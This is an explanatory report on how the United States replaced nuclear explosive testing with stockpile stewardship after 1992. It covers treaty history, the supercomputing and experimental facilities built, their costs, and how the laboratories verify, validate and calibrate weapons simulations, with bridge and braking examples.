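# What nuclear test bans revealed about replacing physical experiments with simulation

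## What did nuclear tests do, and why did they stop?

A nuclear explosive test detonates a device that releases energy from a self-sustaining chain reaction. Eight countries have carried out more than 2,000 of these tests since July 1945. The United States, which accounts for about half, carried out its last on 23 September 1992. It kept its weapons and has since judged their condition using computer simulations, measurements from old tests and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Engineers rarely have to vouch for a machine for more than thirty years without running it. How well this has worked matters outside weapons policy too, because the same problem arises wherever people hope to calculate a result instead of measuring it, including in forecasts of how fast AI could do research.

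The counts below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, which a US advocacy group last reviewed in October 2025.

| Country | In the atmosphere | Underground | Total | First test | Last test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 215 | 815 | 1,030 | July 1945 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 219 | 496 | 715 | August 1949 | October 1990 |
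| France | 50 | 160 | 210 | February 1960 | January 1996 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 24 | 45 | October 1952 | November 1991 |
| China | 23 | 22 | 45 | October 1964 | July 1996 |
| North Korea | 0 | 6 | 6 | October 2006 | September 2017 |
| India | 0 | 3 | 3 | May 1974 | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 2 | 2 | May 1998 | May 1998 |
| All | 528 | 1,528 | 2,056 | | |

These figures depend slightly on how tests are counted. Newer US government lists give 1,054 American tests because they include 24 joint tests with Britain that the table puts in the British row. For India and Pakistan, simultaneous explosions count as one test.

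### How testing ended

No country tested nuclear weapons in 1959, and only France did in 1960. The Soviet Union and the United States then resumed testing, and 1962 became the busiest year on record, with 178 explosions.

The first treaty to limit testing, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Congressional Digest's *Overview of the CTBT* (1999) traces it to worldwide protest over radioactive debris from the hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s, and to a wish to reduce US-Soviet confrontation after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The treaty did not ban underground explosions, so most testing moved underground. A second agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, capped the size of a test at 150 kilotons (the force of 150,000 tons of TNT), as Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026) recount in *Does nuclear stockpile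 stewardship's science diminish global security?* The cap did little to change the pace of testing, with 55 tests worldwide in 1974 and 57 in 1984.

Meanwhile, countries without nuclear weapons had gained a stake in whether testing ended. In *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, Goodman and Mallin describe how China's first test in 1964 helped push governments to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to seek nuclear weapons. The treaty's preamble calls for an end to all test explosions. In 1995 its members agreed to extend it indefinitely, partly because the nuclear powers promised to finish negotiating a complete test ban by 1996. Goodman and Mallin are retired US arms control officials, and Mallin helped negotiate the ban.

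The end of the Cold War led the United States to stop testing, after the Soviet Union had already stopped. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a spending authorisation bill containing the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell Amendment, which imposed a nine-month moratorium on nuclear explosive tests. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) is an insider's account of what followed, as Victor Reis ran the Energy Department's weapons programmes from 1993 to 1999. Bill Clinton took office in January 1993 and ordered a review of how many more tests the country should conduct and whether it should support a complete ban. The moratorium was due to run out in June, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021), a recollection by the then acting head of the US arms control agency, who had a vote in the review. On 3 July Clinton announced that he was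 extending the moratorium until at least September 1994. He said the Energy Department would keep the ability to test again and the government would "explore other means of maintaining our confidence" in the weapons.

The United States stopped testing for reasons of foreign policy, not because simulation had become good enough to take over, and then looked for a substitute. Some of the people who would have to build that substitute had advised against stopping. George Miller, a weapons designer who later directed Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told a congressional panel in March 1992, "We are not ready today for significantly reduced nuclear test limits." He quotes this testimony in a November 2025 paper, *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, which reaches the opposite conclusion about the present (Miller, 2025).

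In August 1995 Clinton went further and backed a "zero yield" treaty, which would forbid even very small nuclear explosions. The size of the permitted explosion had mattered technically because, as Miller explains, a smaller test produces fewer kinds of data, and less valuable data. The UN General Assembly endorsed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3 (*The CTBT at 30*, speech by the director of the Arms Control Association, September 2026). Clinton signed it two weeks later and attached conditions when he sent it to the Senate. The country would run a stockpile stewardship programme to maintain and assess its weapons without nuclear explosive tests. If the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a critical weapon type, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and test.

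The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999. Party politics and doubts about detecting cheating played a part, but the objection most relevant to this report was scientific. Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, who had all held senior national security posts, wrote to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that nobody had yet made the scientific case that the weapons could be maintained over the long term without tests. They said the stewardship programme was too immature to judge. Reis and colleagues, who built or worked for that programme, concede that the scepticism was "arguably justified" at the time.

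The treaty has still not entered into force. According to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026), a notice from the CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 specific states have all ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. Islands Business' *Tonga ratifies global nuclear test ban treaty in Pacific milestone* lists the nine states: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

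So the American halt remains a test moratorium, a policy that a president could reverse. It has some legal support. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, points out that a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its central purpose before it takes effect, so the United States would have to withdraw its signature before testing. In October 2025 President Trump announced on social media that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that no nuclear explosions were planned, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* noted in September 2026 that none had followed.

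US officials accuse China of conducting a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020, and Trump has accused Russia of testing too. Both governments deny it (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Seismic data on the 2020 event are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association speech *The CTBT at 30* (October 2026). The treaty allows short-notice inspections that might settle such disputes, but only once it is in force.

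### What the tests were for

The Arms Control Association classifies the overwhelming majority of nuclear tests as either weapons development or studies of weapons' effects. Prager and Córdova Carrizales likewise write that the main purpose of US tests was to develop new designs, not to certify reliability. Miller disagrees with those two about almost everything else in nuclear policy, but he too writes that until very late in the testing era, designers' serious questions concerned new concepts, or designs that went well beyond anything already tested. The laboratories also ran a small number of "stockpile confidence" tests to check whether weapons already in service still worked.

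The United States tested so many nuclear devices because it was designing so many weapons. According to Reis and colleagues, it built about 70,000 warheads of more than 70 types during the Cold War, and at the height of the effort it exploded roughly one device a week in Nevada. Two laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, competed to design the warheads, and a third, Sandia, did much of the engineering. New types kept replacing old ones, so few weapons stayed in service long enough for aging to be much of a concern.

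In 1974 Miller joined a group working on a bomb called the B77. The design relied on some new concepts whose behaviour could not yet be calculated, and it did not perform as expected in a development test. Miller took over the group, which designed, built and successfully tested a completely different version within about four months. He tells the story because he thinks bureaucracy, for reasons unrelated to testing, would prevent today's weapons complex from moving that fast. The story also shows that tests were most useful for showing confident people that a new idea was wrong.

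Tests also trained the laboratories' staff, a purpose that official categories leave out. Reis and colleagues call the tests "final exams" for the laboratories' scientists and engineers as well as for the warheads. A designer made a prediction, and a test some weeks or months later showed how accurate it was. People who had been through this several times learned how far to trust their own calculations. The planners of the moratorium worried from the start about losing this training. The 1994 defence authorisation act directed the government to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons.

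### What a test could not show

Miller argues that tests were never the proof that weapons worked. If they had been, ending them would have removed that proof. His view carries weight because he was responsible for more than a dozen tests as a designer in the 1970s and directed Livermore from 2006 to 2012.

He first points out that the laboratories never tested any weapon often enough to draw statistical conclusions, either in one configuration or across the range of conditions it might meet. For comparison, suppose a car maker wants to claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of its airbags will inflate. It would have to fire 299 airbags without a failure, because if the true rate were exactly 99%, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 299. At the same confidence level, one successful firing rules out only airbags that fail more than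 95% of the time. The United States conducted 1,030 tests for more than 70 types of warhead, an average of fewer than fifteen per type, and the total includes tests of weapons effects and of designs that failed.

Miller writes that, with very few exceptions, no weapon in the stockpile was ever tested in anything resembling its intended use. Either the device or the conditions differed from those in deployment, sometimes extensively, and each test covered only one set of conditions. Using a test in Nevada to predict how a weapon on a submarine would perform therefore required calculation and technical judgement. This was true even of the confidence tests on deployed weapons.

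Nuclear tests also yielded less data than an outsider might expect, because little information about the interior of an exploding device reaches the instruments outside. Scientists could infer the total energy released, which they never measured directly, and some other broad features. They rarely learned why a device had behaved as it did, since many different accounts of what happened inside could fit the same measurements. To find out why, they turned to simulations and non-nuclear experiments.

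Miller's central claim is that tests never certified a nuclear weapon and were "frequently not even the most important part of the process." Experts certified a weapon by examining the test data, the calculations, the non-nuclear experiments and the distance between expected performance and failure, arguing about them, and then stating their confidence. Certification was a judgement during the testing era and, he says, still is.

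Miller is not a neutral source on the limits of testing. Reis and colleagues list him among the six laboratory leaders who first planned the replacement programme, and he wrote the 2025 paper to rebut Mark Schneider, a defence analyst who wants the country to test again. His case is stronger if the tests proved little, because the country then lost little by stopping them. Prager and Córdova Carrizales, who would like the stewardship programme to shrink, repeat his claim with approval, but they are quoting him, so they add no independent evidence. Most of the records that would show how large the compromises were are secret. The statistical point does not depend on Miller's word, though, because it follows from the published counts. And Miller already knew the limits of testing in 1992, when he told Congress that the country was not ready to give it up.

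Those two positions are more compatible than they first appear. A test explained little and was poor evidence that the ten-thousandth copy of a warhead would work in wartime. But it was very good at exposing mistakes that nobody had thought to look for, as happened when the first B77 design performed badly. A test could do this because a real explosion is affected by everything in the weapon, including whatever people left out of their calculations.

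### Simulation and the words for checking it

In a complaint quoted by Miller, Schneider says that people put virtually nothing into service without testing the finished product. Schneider adds that even for bridges, which are too expensive to break, engineers often test scale models to destruction.

An engineer wants to know how far the middle of a 20-metre steel footbridge, resting on a support at each end, sinks under a load of about one tonne. A *simulation* is a computer program that calculates this by solving equations for how the steel bends. It might give 10 millimetres.

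*Verification* means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. For a plain beam with a load in the middle there is a textbook answer:

sag = F L³ / (48 E I)

Here F is the load, L is the length, E is the stiffness of the steel, and I is a number that depends on the shape of the beam's cross-section. If the formula also gives 10 millimetres, the program has passed. This check doesn't use measurements from a real bridge, so the equations could still be the wrong ones for this bridge.

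*Validation* means comparing the results with real-world measurements to see whether they are accurate enough for a stated use. The engineer puts the load on the actual bridge and measures a sag of 12 millimetres, 2 more than calculated. That error hardly matters if the sag only has to stay under 40 millimetres, but it matters a great deal if a pipe runs 11 millimetres below the beam, because the beam would hit it.

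*Calibration* means adjusting numbers inside the simulation until its results match known measurements. The engineer lowers E by a sixth, as if the steel were softer than the supplier said, and the program gives 12 millimetres, which matches the measurement exactly. This match is not evidence that the simulation is accurate, because the engineer changed E to produce it.

Now suppose that the steel was fine and the ground caused the extra sag, with each support sinking 2 millimetres under its half of the load. Either explanation gives 12 millimetres. With the load a quarter of the way along the bridge, the calibrated program predicts a sag of about 8.3 millimetres in the middle, while the real bridge sinks about 8.9. That error is small, but it grows when the engineer uses the program for a bridge twice as long, with the same beam, load and supports. This is *extrapolation*, the use of a simulation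 for conditions or designs outside those that anyone has checked it against. Sag from bending grows with the cube of the length, so the calibrated program predicts 96 millimetres, but the true figure is 82. The uncalibrated program would have predicted 80, so adjusting it to fit the first bridge made it worse at predicting the second.

Loading the finished bridge is a *whole-system test*, a trial of the complete object. Exposing this particular mistake did not require another such test. If the engineer had stretched a single bar of the steel in a laboratory, he or she would have found that its stiffness was normal and looked at the supports. But testing more steel bars would never have revealed that the ground was soft.

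During the testing era, the weapons laboratories were in much the same position as this engineer. Miller writes that their simulations needed extensive calibration to individual tests before anyone could extrapolate from them, and that different tests within one family of designs often needed different calibrations. When the adjustment changes from one case to the next, the underlying model is wrong or incomplete. This was tolerable while testing continued, because the next explosion would show whether the adjusted program's predictions were wrong. As the programs, instruments and non-nuclear experiments improved, the laboratories needed far fewer tests to develop a new concept. Miller says this held only as long as the new design stayed reasonably close to designs that had already been tested, and he applies the same condition to the present programme.

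## What was built to replace the tests?

Victor Reis took charge of the Energy Department's weapons programmes in August 1993, a month after Clinton extended the moratorium. The weapons laboratories had traditionally opposed a complete test ban, and Reis had to persuade them to work under one. He told Spivey (2020), in *The architect of stockpile stewardship*, that he asked each of the three laboratory directors to send a senior weapons designer and a senior scientist to a private meeting away from the office. There he told them that they were unlikely to build or test any more weapons. Their new job would be to use experiments and simulations to find out whether the old ones were still sound. He thinks the laboratories were sceptical, but willing to try if they got the money.

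Officials at the Defense Department told Reis that the idea made no sense, because they always tested aeroplanes before flying them. Reis suggested that General John Shalikashvili, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ask the laboratory directors face to face whether they could maintain the weapons without testing. Shalikashvili did so, and said that somebody should ask again every year. This became the annual assessment, in which the directors report on the weapons' condition and say whether a test is needed.

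### The plan and its first review

Ernest Moniz, a senior Energy Department official in the programme's early years and later energy secretary, described the plan at an anniversary conference. "The concept was elegantly simple; it was only a question of doing it," he said, according to Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015). Scientists would break the explosion down into its component processes, measure each one in the laboratory, and use the measurements to check a simulation of that process. They would then join the simulations into one of the whole explosion and compare the result with archived test data.

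A car maker that gave up crash tests could work the same way. It would measure how the steel crumples and how the airbag fills, combine the two in a simulated crash, and compare the simulation with films of old crashes. Those films, which show only old cars, would be its only check on how the parts of a whole car affect one another.

According to Reis and colleagues, the planners assumed that the United States would spend the next twenty years maintaining between 1,500 and 5,000 weapons of much the same types as it already had. They recommended that each laboratory get one large new project and one powerful computer, which may have helped the three rival laboratories agree on a plan. The projects were also meant to show other countries that American weapons scientists were still competent.

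In 1994 the Energy Department asked JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government, to review the plan. Drell, Callan and colleagues (1994), in *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship*, concluded that a strong programme was essential to maintain US confidence in its weapons under a test ban. They endorsed most of the proposed experimental facilities, above all the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore. They advised against very small nuclear tests because they thought the benefits would be too small to justify the cost and the damage to non-proliferation. But they warned that the consequences of going ten years without testing were hard to foresee.

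Mello (1995) questioned this endorsement in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, a critique for the citizens' group Tri-Valley CAREs. He objected that several JASON members, including the chairman, had close ties to the Energy Department. He also pointed out that the department had never asked JASON which projects were essential or whether they were worth their cost. The second complaint arguably deserves more weight because it concerns what JASON was asked rather than who its members were, and the review partly supports it.

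Drell and colleagues called the laser the most scientifically valuable of the proposals, but that does not make it the most useful for maintaining weapons. They put off a decision on one proposed machine and wanted more experience with X-ray experiments before anyone spent $400 million on a more advanced facility.

They also recommended completing a national archive of data from past tests before the people who understood the data retired. By 2000 the laboratories were entering records of more than 1,000 tests into databases and filming interviews with old designers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2000). A Los Alamos archivist told the magazine that many details had survived almost as folklore.

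### Computers 10,000 times faster

The planners wanted computers 10,000 times faster than the fastest of the day and a million times faster than the ones weapons designers routinely used. They thought they had ten years. Computer speeds were then doubling about every 18 months, which would make computers about 100 times faster in a decade. To become 10,000 times faster in that time, they would have to double in speed every nine months.

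The figure of 10,000 is loose. The target was 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion calculations per second, so a 10,000-fold increase would mean a starting point of about 10 billion. But Drell and colleagues put the 1994 world record at about 140 billion, which makes the target only about 700 times faster. *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, also gives a factor of 10,000, but relative to the computers that designers had originally used for the weapons.

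The laboratories chose 100 teraflops because they calculated that they would need about that much to begin moving from two-dimensional to three-dimensional simulations, according to the Department of Energy's official history, *25 Years of Accomplishments*. A two-dimensional simulation of a bottle treats the bottle as perfectly round. It calculates one slice, from the centre line to the glass, and assumes that every other slice is the same. If the bottle has a dent in one side, the program has to cover the whole bottle. Aging and manufacturing flaws rarely affect an object evenly all the way round, so the people who look after old weapons need three-dimensional simulations. With 100 cells in each direction, a slice has 10,000 cells and the whole bottle has a million, so the work grows about a hundredfold. Halving the width of the cells for a sharper picture multiplies their number by eight.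 It usually doubles the number of time steps too, which makes the calculation sixteen times as long.

GAO reports that the department wanted the new programs by 2004 so that designers with experience of real tests could help check the results before they retired.

In 1995 the department set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative to build the machines and write the programs. Several supercomputer manufacturers were failing at the time, government orders had fallen after the Cold War, and personal computers were taking over the market. The initiative's founders decided to join thousands of mass-produced processors into single machines and paid computer companies to help develop the technology. JASON's reviewers had correctly predicted that scientific computing would come to depend on chips designed for the mass market, but they expected much of the work to run on networks of desktop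 workstations. They admitted that computing had been a small part of their study.

The dates and speeds below come mainly from the Energy Department's history and from Sandia National Laboratories' *Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASCI) Program Plan*, which covers 2001 to 2005.

| Machine | Laboratory | Year | Speed or distinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASCI Red | Sandia | 1996 | First computer to reach 1 teraflops |
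| Blue Pacific and Blue Mountain | Livermore and Los Alamos | 1998 | About 3 teraflops each |
| ASCI White | Livermore | 2000 | 12.3 teraflops |
| Purple | Livermore | 2005 | 100 teraflops, the original goal |
| Blue Gene/L | Livermore | 2007 | 500 teraflops |
| Roadrunner | Los Alamos | 2008 | 1,000 teraflops (1 petaflops) |
| Sequoia | Livermore | 2012 | About 17,000 teraflops |
| Sierra | Livermore | 2018 | Helped the US regain the top of the world rankings |
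| El Capitan | Livermore | 2024 | More than 1 million teraflops (1 exaflops) |

El Capitan, which the department had planned for 2023, took first place in the world ranking in November 2024. Miller estimates that the laboratories' computers are now ten million times more capable than they were thirty years ago.

The faster machines needed programs that could run on them. The old weapons programs carried out their instructions in sequence, so programmers had to adapt them to divide the work among thousands of processors. Paul Messina, an adviser to the initiative, said in Route Fifty's *Supercomputing's next frontier strains software* (1999) that it was spending $100 million a year on this work in early 1999. Charles McMillan, a later director of Los Alamos, recalled at the anniversary conference that the laboratories had been expert users of the older Cray supercomputers but did not know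 how to do what they needed on the new ones.

JASON's reviewers concluded that staff and software accounted for most of the cost of weapons computing. They heard about one weapons-related exercise that had used less than a year of computer time but more than 45 person-years of work, most of it spent running the software and interpreting the results. A machine 10,000 times faster would have saved that project less than a year of computing and, unless it also changed how people worked, very little labour.

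### The experimental facilities

A simulation is only as accurate as the measurements it is based on, so the planners spent heavily on laboratories. The table lists the main facilities. Its figures for the laser and the X-ray machines are from Air & Space Forces Magazine and are as of early 2000.

| Facility | Laboratory | Purpose | Cost, timing or status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Ignition Facility | Livermore | Uses lasers to study matter at extreme temperatures and pressures, and to attempt fusion | $1.2 billion; nearly two years late and more than $200 million over budget |
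| Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility (DARHT) | Los Alamos | Takes X-ray pictures of materials as conventional explosives drive them inward | Nearly $260 million; first X-ray machine running, second due in 2002 |
| Microsystems and Engineering Sciences Applications Complex | Sandia | Develops electronics that can withstand radiation | Had supplied about 3,000 specialised chips for the navy by 2016 |
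| Atlas | Los Alamos | Uses electrical pulses to compress larger samples than a laser can | JASON expected it to cost about $43 million and open in 1998 |
| Neutron Science Center (LANSCE) | Los Alamos | Uses neutrons to examine materials | Already running in 1994 |
| Z machine | Sandia | Uses electrical pulses to create extreme conditions | In use for stewardship by 2016 |

Construction of the laser did not finish until 2009. Air & Space Forces Magazine blamed the delay on poor management and unforeseen technical problems. Scientists also kept up subcritical experiments at the Nevada site, partly to preserve the skills they would need if the country ever tested again.

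The Energy Department concedes in its history that none of these facilities could completely replace underground testing. Each gives accurate data about part of the problem, and scientists rely on the simulations to put the parts together.

### What it cost

The planners estimated in 1993 that the new weapons strategy would cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years. Charles Curtis, a former deputy energy secretary, later said that Congress had committed $4.5 billion a year, and Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the same figure for 2000. But the House of Representatives tried to cut $600 million from the programme's budget for 2000.

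Reis and colleagues write that the estimate was about what the country had been spending on "the nuclear testing program." Miller gives a much lower figure for the 1985 testing budget, $548 million, or $1.649 billion in today's money. Prices rose by about a third between 1985 and 1993, so the same tests would have cost roughly $730 million when the planners made their estimate, about a sixth of what they were asking for. The difference is probably that Miller counts only the tests, while Reis and colleagues mean the whole effort of designing, building and testing weapons.

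Miller gives $3.28 billion as the present research, testing and engineering budget of the NNSA, the agency that runs stewardship. That excludes the plants that make and refurbish weapons, so it covers less than the 1993 estimate did. After adjusting for inflation, it is about twice the 1985 testing budget of $548 million. This does not mean that simulation costs twice as much as testing, because the 1985 figure presumably leaves out most of what the laboratories spent on computers, non-nuclear experiments and research staff.

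The two numbers imply that bringing back testing on the old scale would take half of the research budget. Miller expects the true cost to be well above his estimate because safety and other rules have multiplied. He is arguing against Mark Schneider, an analyst who wants to resume testing and claims that one year's spending on the Livermore laser would pay for the tests the country needs. The laser costs about $400 million a year to run, a quarter of Miller's figure for testing. But Schneider has a small number of tests in mind, while Miller is pricing a full Cold War programme, so Miller's figures don't settle how much a few tests would cost.

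Computing accounted for only about an eighth of the programme's cost. GAO reported in 1999 that the initiative would cost about $5.2 billion over the budget years 1996 to 2004, or about $580 million a year. Between 1995 and 1999, the estimated cost of the initiative up to 2001 rose from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion. GAO attributed some of the increase to the shift from tests to simulation and some to poor estimating. The department could not tell which projects were over budget because it did not track their individual costs. An earlier GAO audit, covered in Nextgov's *GAO* (1998), had found that the department's 42 existing supercomputers ran at an average of 59% of capacity while it planned to buy five more.

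Changes in the workforce are harder to trace than spending. The Cold War weapons complex employed more than 100,000 skilled workers in nine states. It then shrank drastically, and the department planned to reduce its floor space from 29.1 million square feet in 1985 to 6.4 million in 2005. Most of the closures affected factories. The laboratories' problem was recruiting good scientists to a field where they would probably never design or test a weapon. The new facilities were meant partly to attract them. They also replaced testing as a check on the scientists' judgment. Bruce Tarter, then director of Livermore, told Air & Space Forces Magazine there was "not a chance in hell" that his staff could avoid fooling themselves without the facilities.

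### How long it took

Official accounts say the programme kept to its schedule. Sandia National Laboratories wrote in the 2001 plan that the computing initiative had met all its major milestones, and *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009), a history Livermore commissioned from one of the initiative's former leaders, says it achieved all its major goals within ten years. But in 1999 GAO's auditors found that the strategic plan was out of date and that most milestones had no definition of success. They could not tell which of several hundred milestones the initiative had met, or even which still mattered. Most of the hardware had arrived on time, although some of it had not passed all its acceptance tests.

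The 100-teraflops goal is easier to check because it is a number. In June 2000 Livermore's magazine, Science & Technology Review (2000), gave the target date as 2004. The plan for 2001 gave it as 2005, and Purple reached 100 teraflops that year. The initiative met the goal within ten years of its first budget, but a year later than it had recently promised. This was about twelve years after the planners had said they had ten years. That is a small delay for a computing project of this size.

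The simulations took much longer to become useful than the machines took to arrive. The laboratories ran their first three-dimensional simulations of the main stages of a nuclear explosion in December 1999 and April 2000, but these were demonstrations. The 2001 plan says that to study some aging problems in enough detail and get an answer within a week or two, the laboratories would need about 25 times the speed and memory of their 3-teraflops machines. They expected full capability by 2010. But the NNSA's *Advanced Simulation and Computing Program Plan FY09* (2008) described the first decade's product as "an initial capability" and made reliable prediction the aim of the second. The Energy Department's history, published in 2022, says that three-dimensional simulations were by then regularly replacing two-dimensional ones in weapons assessments, and that routine high-resolution studies in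 three dimensions would be run on El Capitan and another new machine.

The programme had earlier successes. By early 2000 the government had certified the stockpile four years in a row, and the laboratories had adapted an old bomb, without a nuclear test, so that it could penetrate the ground. New simulations helped show that the bomb's structure was strong enough. But the explosive part was an old design, and the laboratories still employed many people who had worked on real tests. For most of its first decade, stewardship relied on knowledge from those tests, which the planners were hurrying to replace.

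The planners gave much less attention to factories. By 2000, only one of seven major production plants was working at close to its Cold War pace, and an internal Energy Department review called for modernising the equipment needed to make and refurbish parts. A Livermore designer worried at the time that new manufacturing processes would introduce defects that the laboratories could no longer test for. Miller now calls the production plants the main bottleneck in the weapons enterprise. *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025), published by CGSR, a research centre at Livermore, similarly argues that the government reorganised the weapons complex after the Cold War to look after existing weapons and never renewed its ability to design and produce new ones in quantity.

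## How do the laboratories decide whether to trust a simulation?

The laboratories check a weapons simulation in stages. They test whether the program solves its equations correctly, whether its models of each part and material agree with experiments, and whether the whole simulation can reproduce old nuclear tests. Then they estimate how wrong it could still be. Other experts, including some from the rival laboratory, look for mistakes. The annual assessment combines these results.

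### Does the program solve its equations?

Verification isn't easy, even though it needs no measurements, because a computer can't solve equations like these exactly. It divides the object into cells and calculates an approximate answer, which usually gets closer to the exact one as the cells get smaller. Programmers therefore repeat the calculation with smaller and smaller cells until the result stops changing, and then say it has converged.

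The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of an expert review requested by Congress, reports that in 2009 even the best supercomputers lacked the memory and speed for weapons simulations to reach convergence with the best physics in the programs. In practice, the laboratories did not estimate the resulting errors.

The equations for the footbridge described earlier give a sag of 10 millimetres, but the real bridge sinks 12 because the ground gives way under the supports. With coarse cells, a program might give 12 millimetres. Cells half as wide might give 10.5, and halving them again might give 10.1. An engineer whose computer could handle only the coarse cells would get the same sag as the real bridge and never check the ground. The committee warned of the same confusion at the laboratories, which lumped numerical errors together with errors in the physics. The laboratories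 could blame the wrong kind of error and spend a lot of money studying it.

El Capitan is well over 10,000 times as fast as Purple, the Livermore machine of 2005. Halving the width of the cells makes a three-dimensional calculation take about sixteen times as long, so the extra speed allows three halvings if it is used for nothing else. The laboratories have used some of it to include physics that, Miller writes, designers had always known was important but older computers could not handle.

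### Testing the parts

Sandia is responsible for many of the non-nuclear components, and it can often test the finished product. According to the National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*, Sandia still needs simulations because it can't test enough copies of some components to get reliable statistics and can't expose them to a nearby nuclear explosion. But in many cases a full physical test can show that a Sandia model is wrong.

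Los Alamos and Livermore have no such option for the nuclear part of the weapon. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) explains that the processes in that part are so extreme and so closely linked that some occur only in a nuclear explosion. The laboratories test what they can. Science & Technology Review's *Assessing the Health of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2010) describes how staff take weapons apart to inspect them and age samples artificially with heat or radiation. They use the results in the simulations.

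Bob Maxwell, a Livermore chemist, told the magazine that testing explosive from a stored weapon may show that it works this month but gives little confidence that it will work a decade from now. To predict that, scientists need a model of how the material changes. Miller describes several ways to check such models. Scientists can measure some effects of aging directly. They can study others in smaller experiments, if the equations hold at both sizes. In other cases, they compare the internal structure of old and new samples and measure the effects of the changes.

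### Comparing simulations with old tests

Only the archived test data come from complete nuclear explosions. A letter from the same committee (National Academies, 2009) describes an archive of oscilloscope traces, film, chemical samples and written notes from more than 1,000 tests. The laboratories use it to set up a standard simulation of each weapon type, investigate defects and approve refurbished weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says its scientists still use data from the Nevada tests to validate and improve their models.

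Laboratory staff now check a simulation against the original oscilloscope traces from past tests, rather than relying on the results reported at the time. A report from the 1970s, for example, may give a quantity calculated from a trace using the assumptions of the time. The staff simulate the explosion, sensors and cables to calculate the trace that the oscilloscope should have drawn, then compare it with the original.

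This work has exposed mistakes in the measurements, the original analysis and the simulations. Some were as simple as a number in the wrong place in a table. In a few cases, finding such an error explained a long-standing disagreement between simulations and tests. Adjusting a program to match a wrong number would have made it worse.

The committee praised the care that went into this but found the archive patchy. Some designers' notebooks were missing, and some data were still in individual scientists' safes. Staff recorded corrections by inserting notes beside the original data, with no formal system for tracking them. The earliest tests had the poorest records and were more likely to include failures. This is a problem because a simulation that reproduces successes may not detect a failure. The laboratories had also concentrated on tests relevant to present weapons and given less attention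 to unusual designs. The committee thought these priorities were reasonable given their budget.

The archive has other limits that more money would not fix. GAO notes that only a few tests were set up to measure the uncertainty in a particular part of the nuclear package. Miller concedes that nobody has tested any of today's weapons in its present aged state. Every simulation of an old weapon is therefore an extrapolation with respect to age, and the laboratories depend on their experiments with aged materials to justify it.

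### Why a perfect match can mislead

*Computer Simulation and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Zimmerman and Dorn, 2002) explains that designers often calibrated their programs by adjusting numbers they did not understand well. The laboratories call these adjustable numbers knobs.

Suppose a car maker has a program that calculates how far a car travels before it stops. The program includes the brakes but leaves out the one second the driver takes to react. Its only adjustable setting is the strength of the brakes, meaning how much speed the car loses each second while braking. The true value is 10 metres per second. After each test, an engineer adjusts the setting until the program gives the measured distance.

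| Speed (metres per second) | Measured stopping distance (metres) | Knob setting that matches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 15 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 40 | 5 |
| 30 | 75 | 6 |

The program now matches every test perfectly, but all three settings are wrong. The engineer then uses it for a wet road, where the brakes are half as effective. At 20 metres per second, the program predicts that the car will stop in 80 metres, but it stops in 60. The engineer next tries a dry road with a tired driver who takes two seconds to react. The car again needs 60 metres, but the program still predicts 40 because nothing in it depends on how tired the driver is. This second error is more dangerous, and further tuning to the original tests would not have revealed it.

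The rising brake setting was a warning sign, because brakes don't normally get stronger as a car goes faster. A better engineer would add a reaction time to the program and use the same settings for every test. The first two tests are enough to work out that the reaction time is one second and that the brakes slow the car by 10 metres per second each second. The program then correctly predicts 75 metres for the third test. This is evidence for the program because the engineer didn't use the third test to choose the settings. An engineer who chooses a new setting for each test has no test left to check the program.

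In 2009 the laboratories still relied on four "knobs", or adjustable parameters, to represent processes they did not understand in detail. The National Academies committee called these processes the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion. To estimate the overall error in their physics, the laboratories set the knobs to reasonable values that best fitted a chosen set of data and then measured the remaining disagreement. This measures how well a program fits past data, but its errors on a new problem could be larger. The committee saw no clear way to estimate a simulation's accuracy for an experiment that nobody has done, so somebody has to judge whether the new case is close enough to the old ones to trust the simulation.

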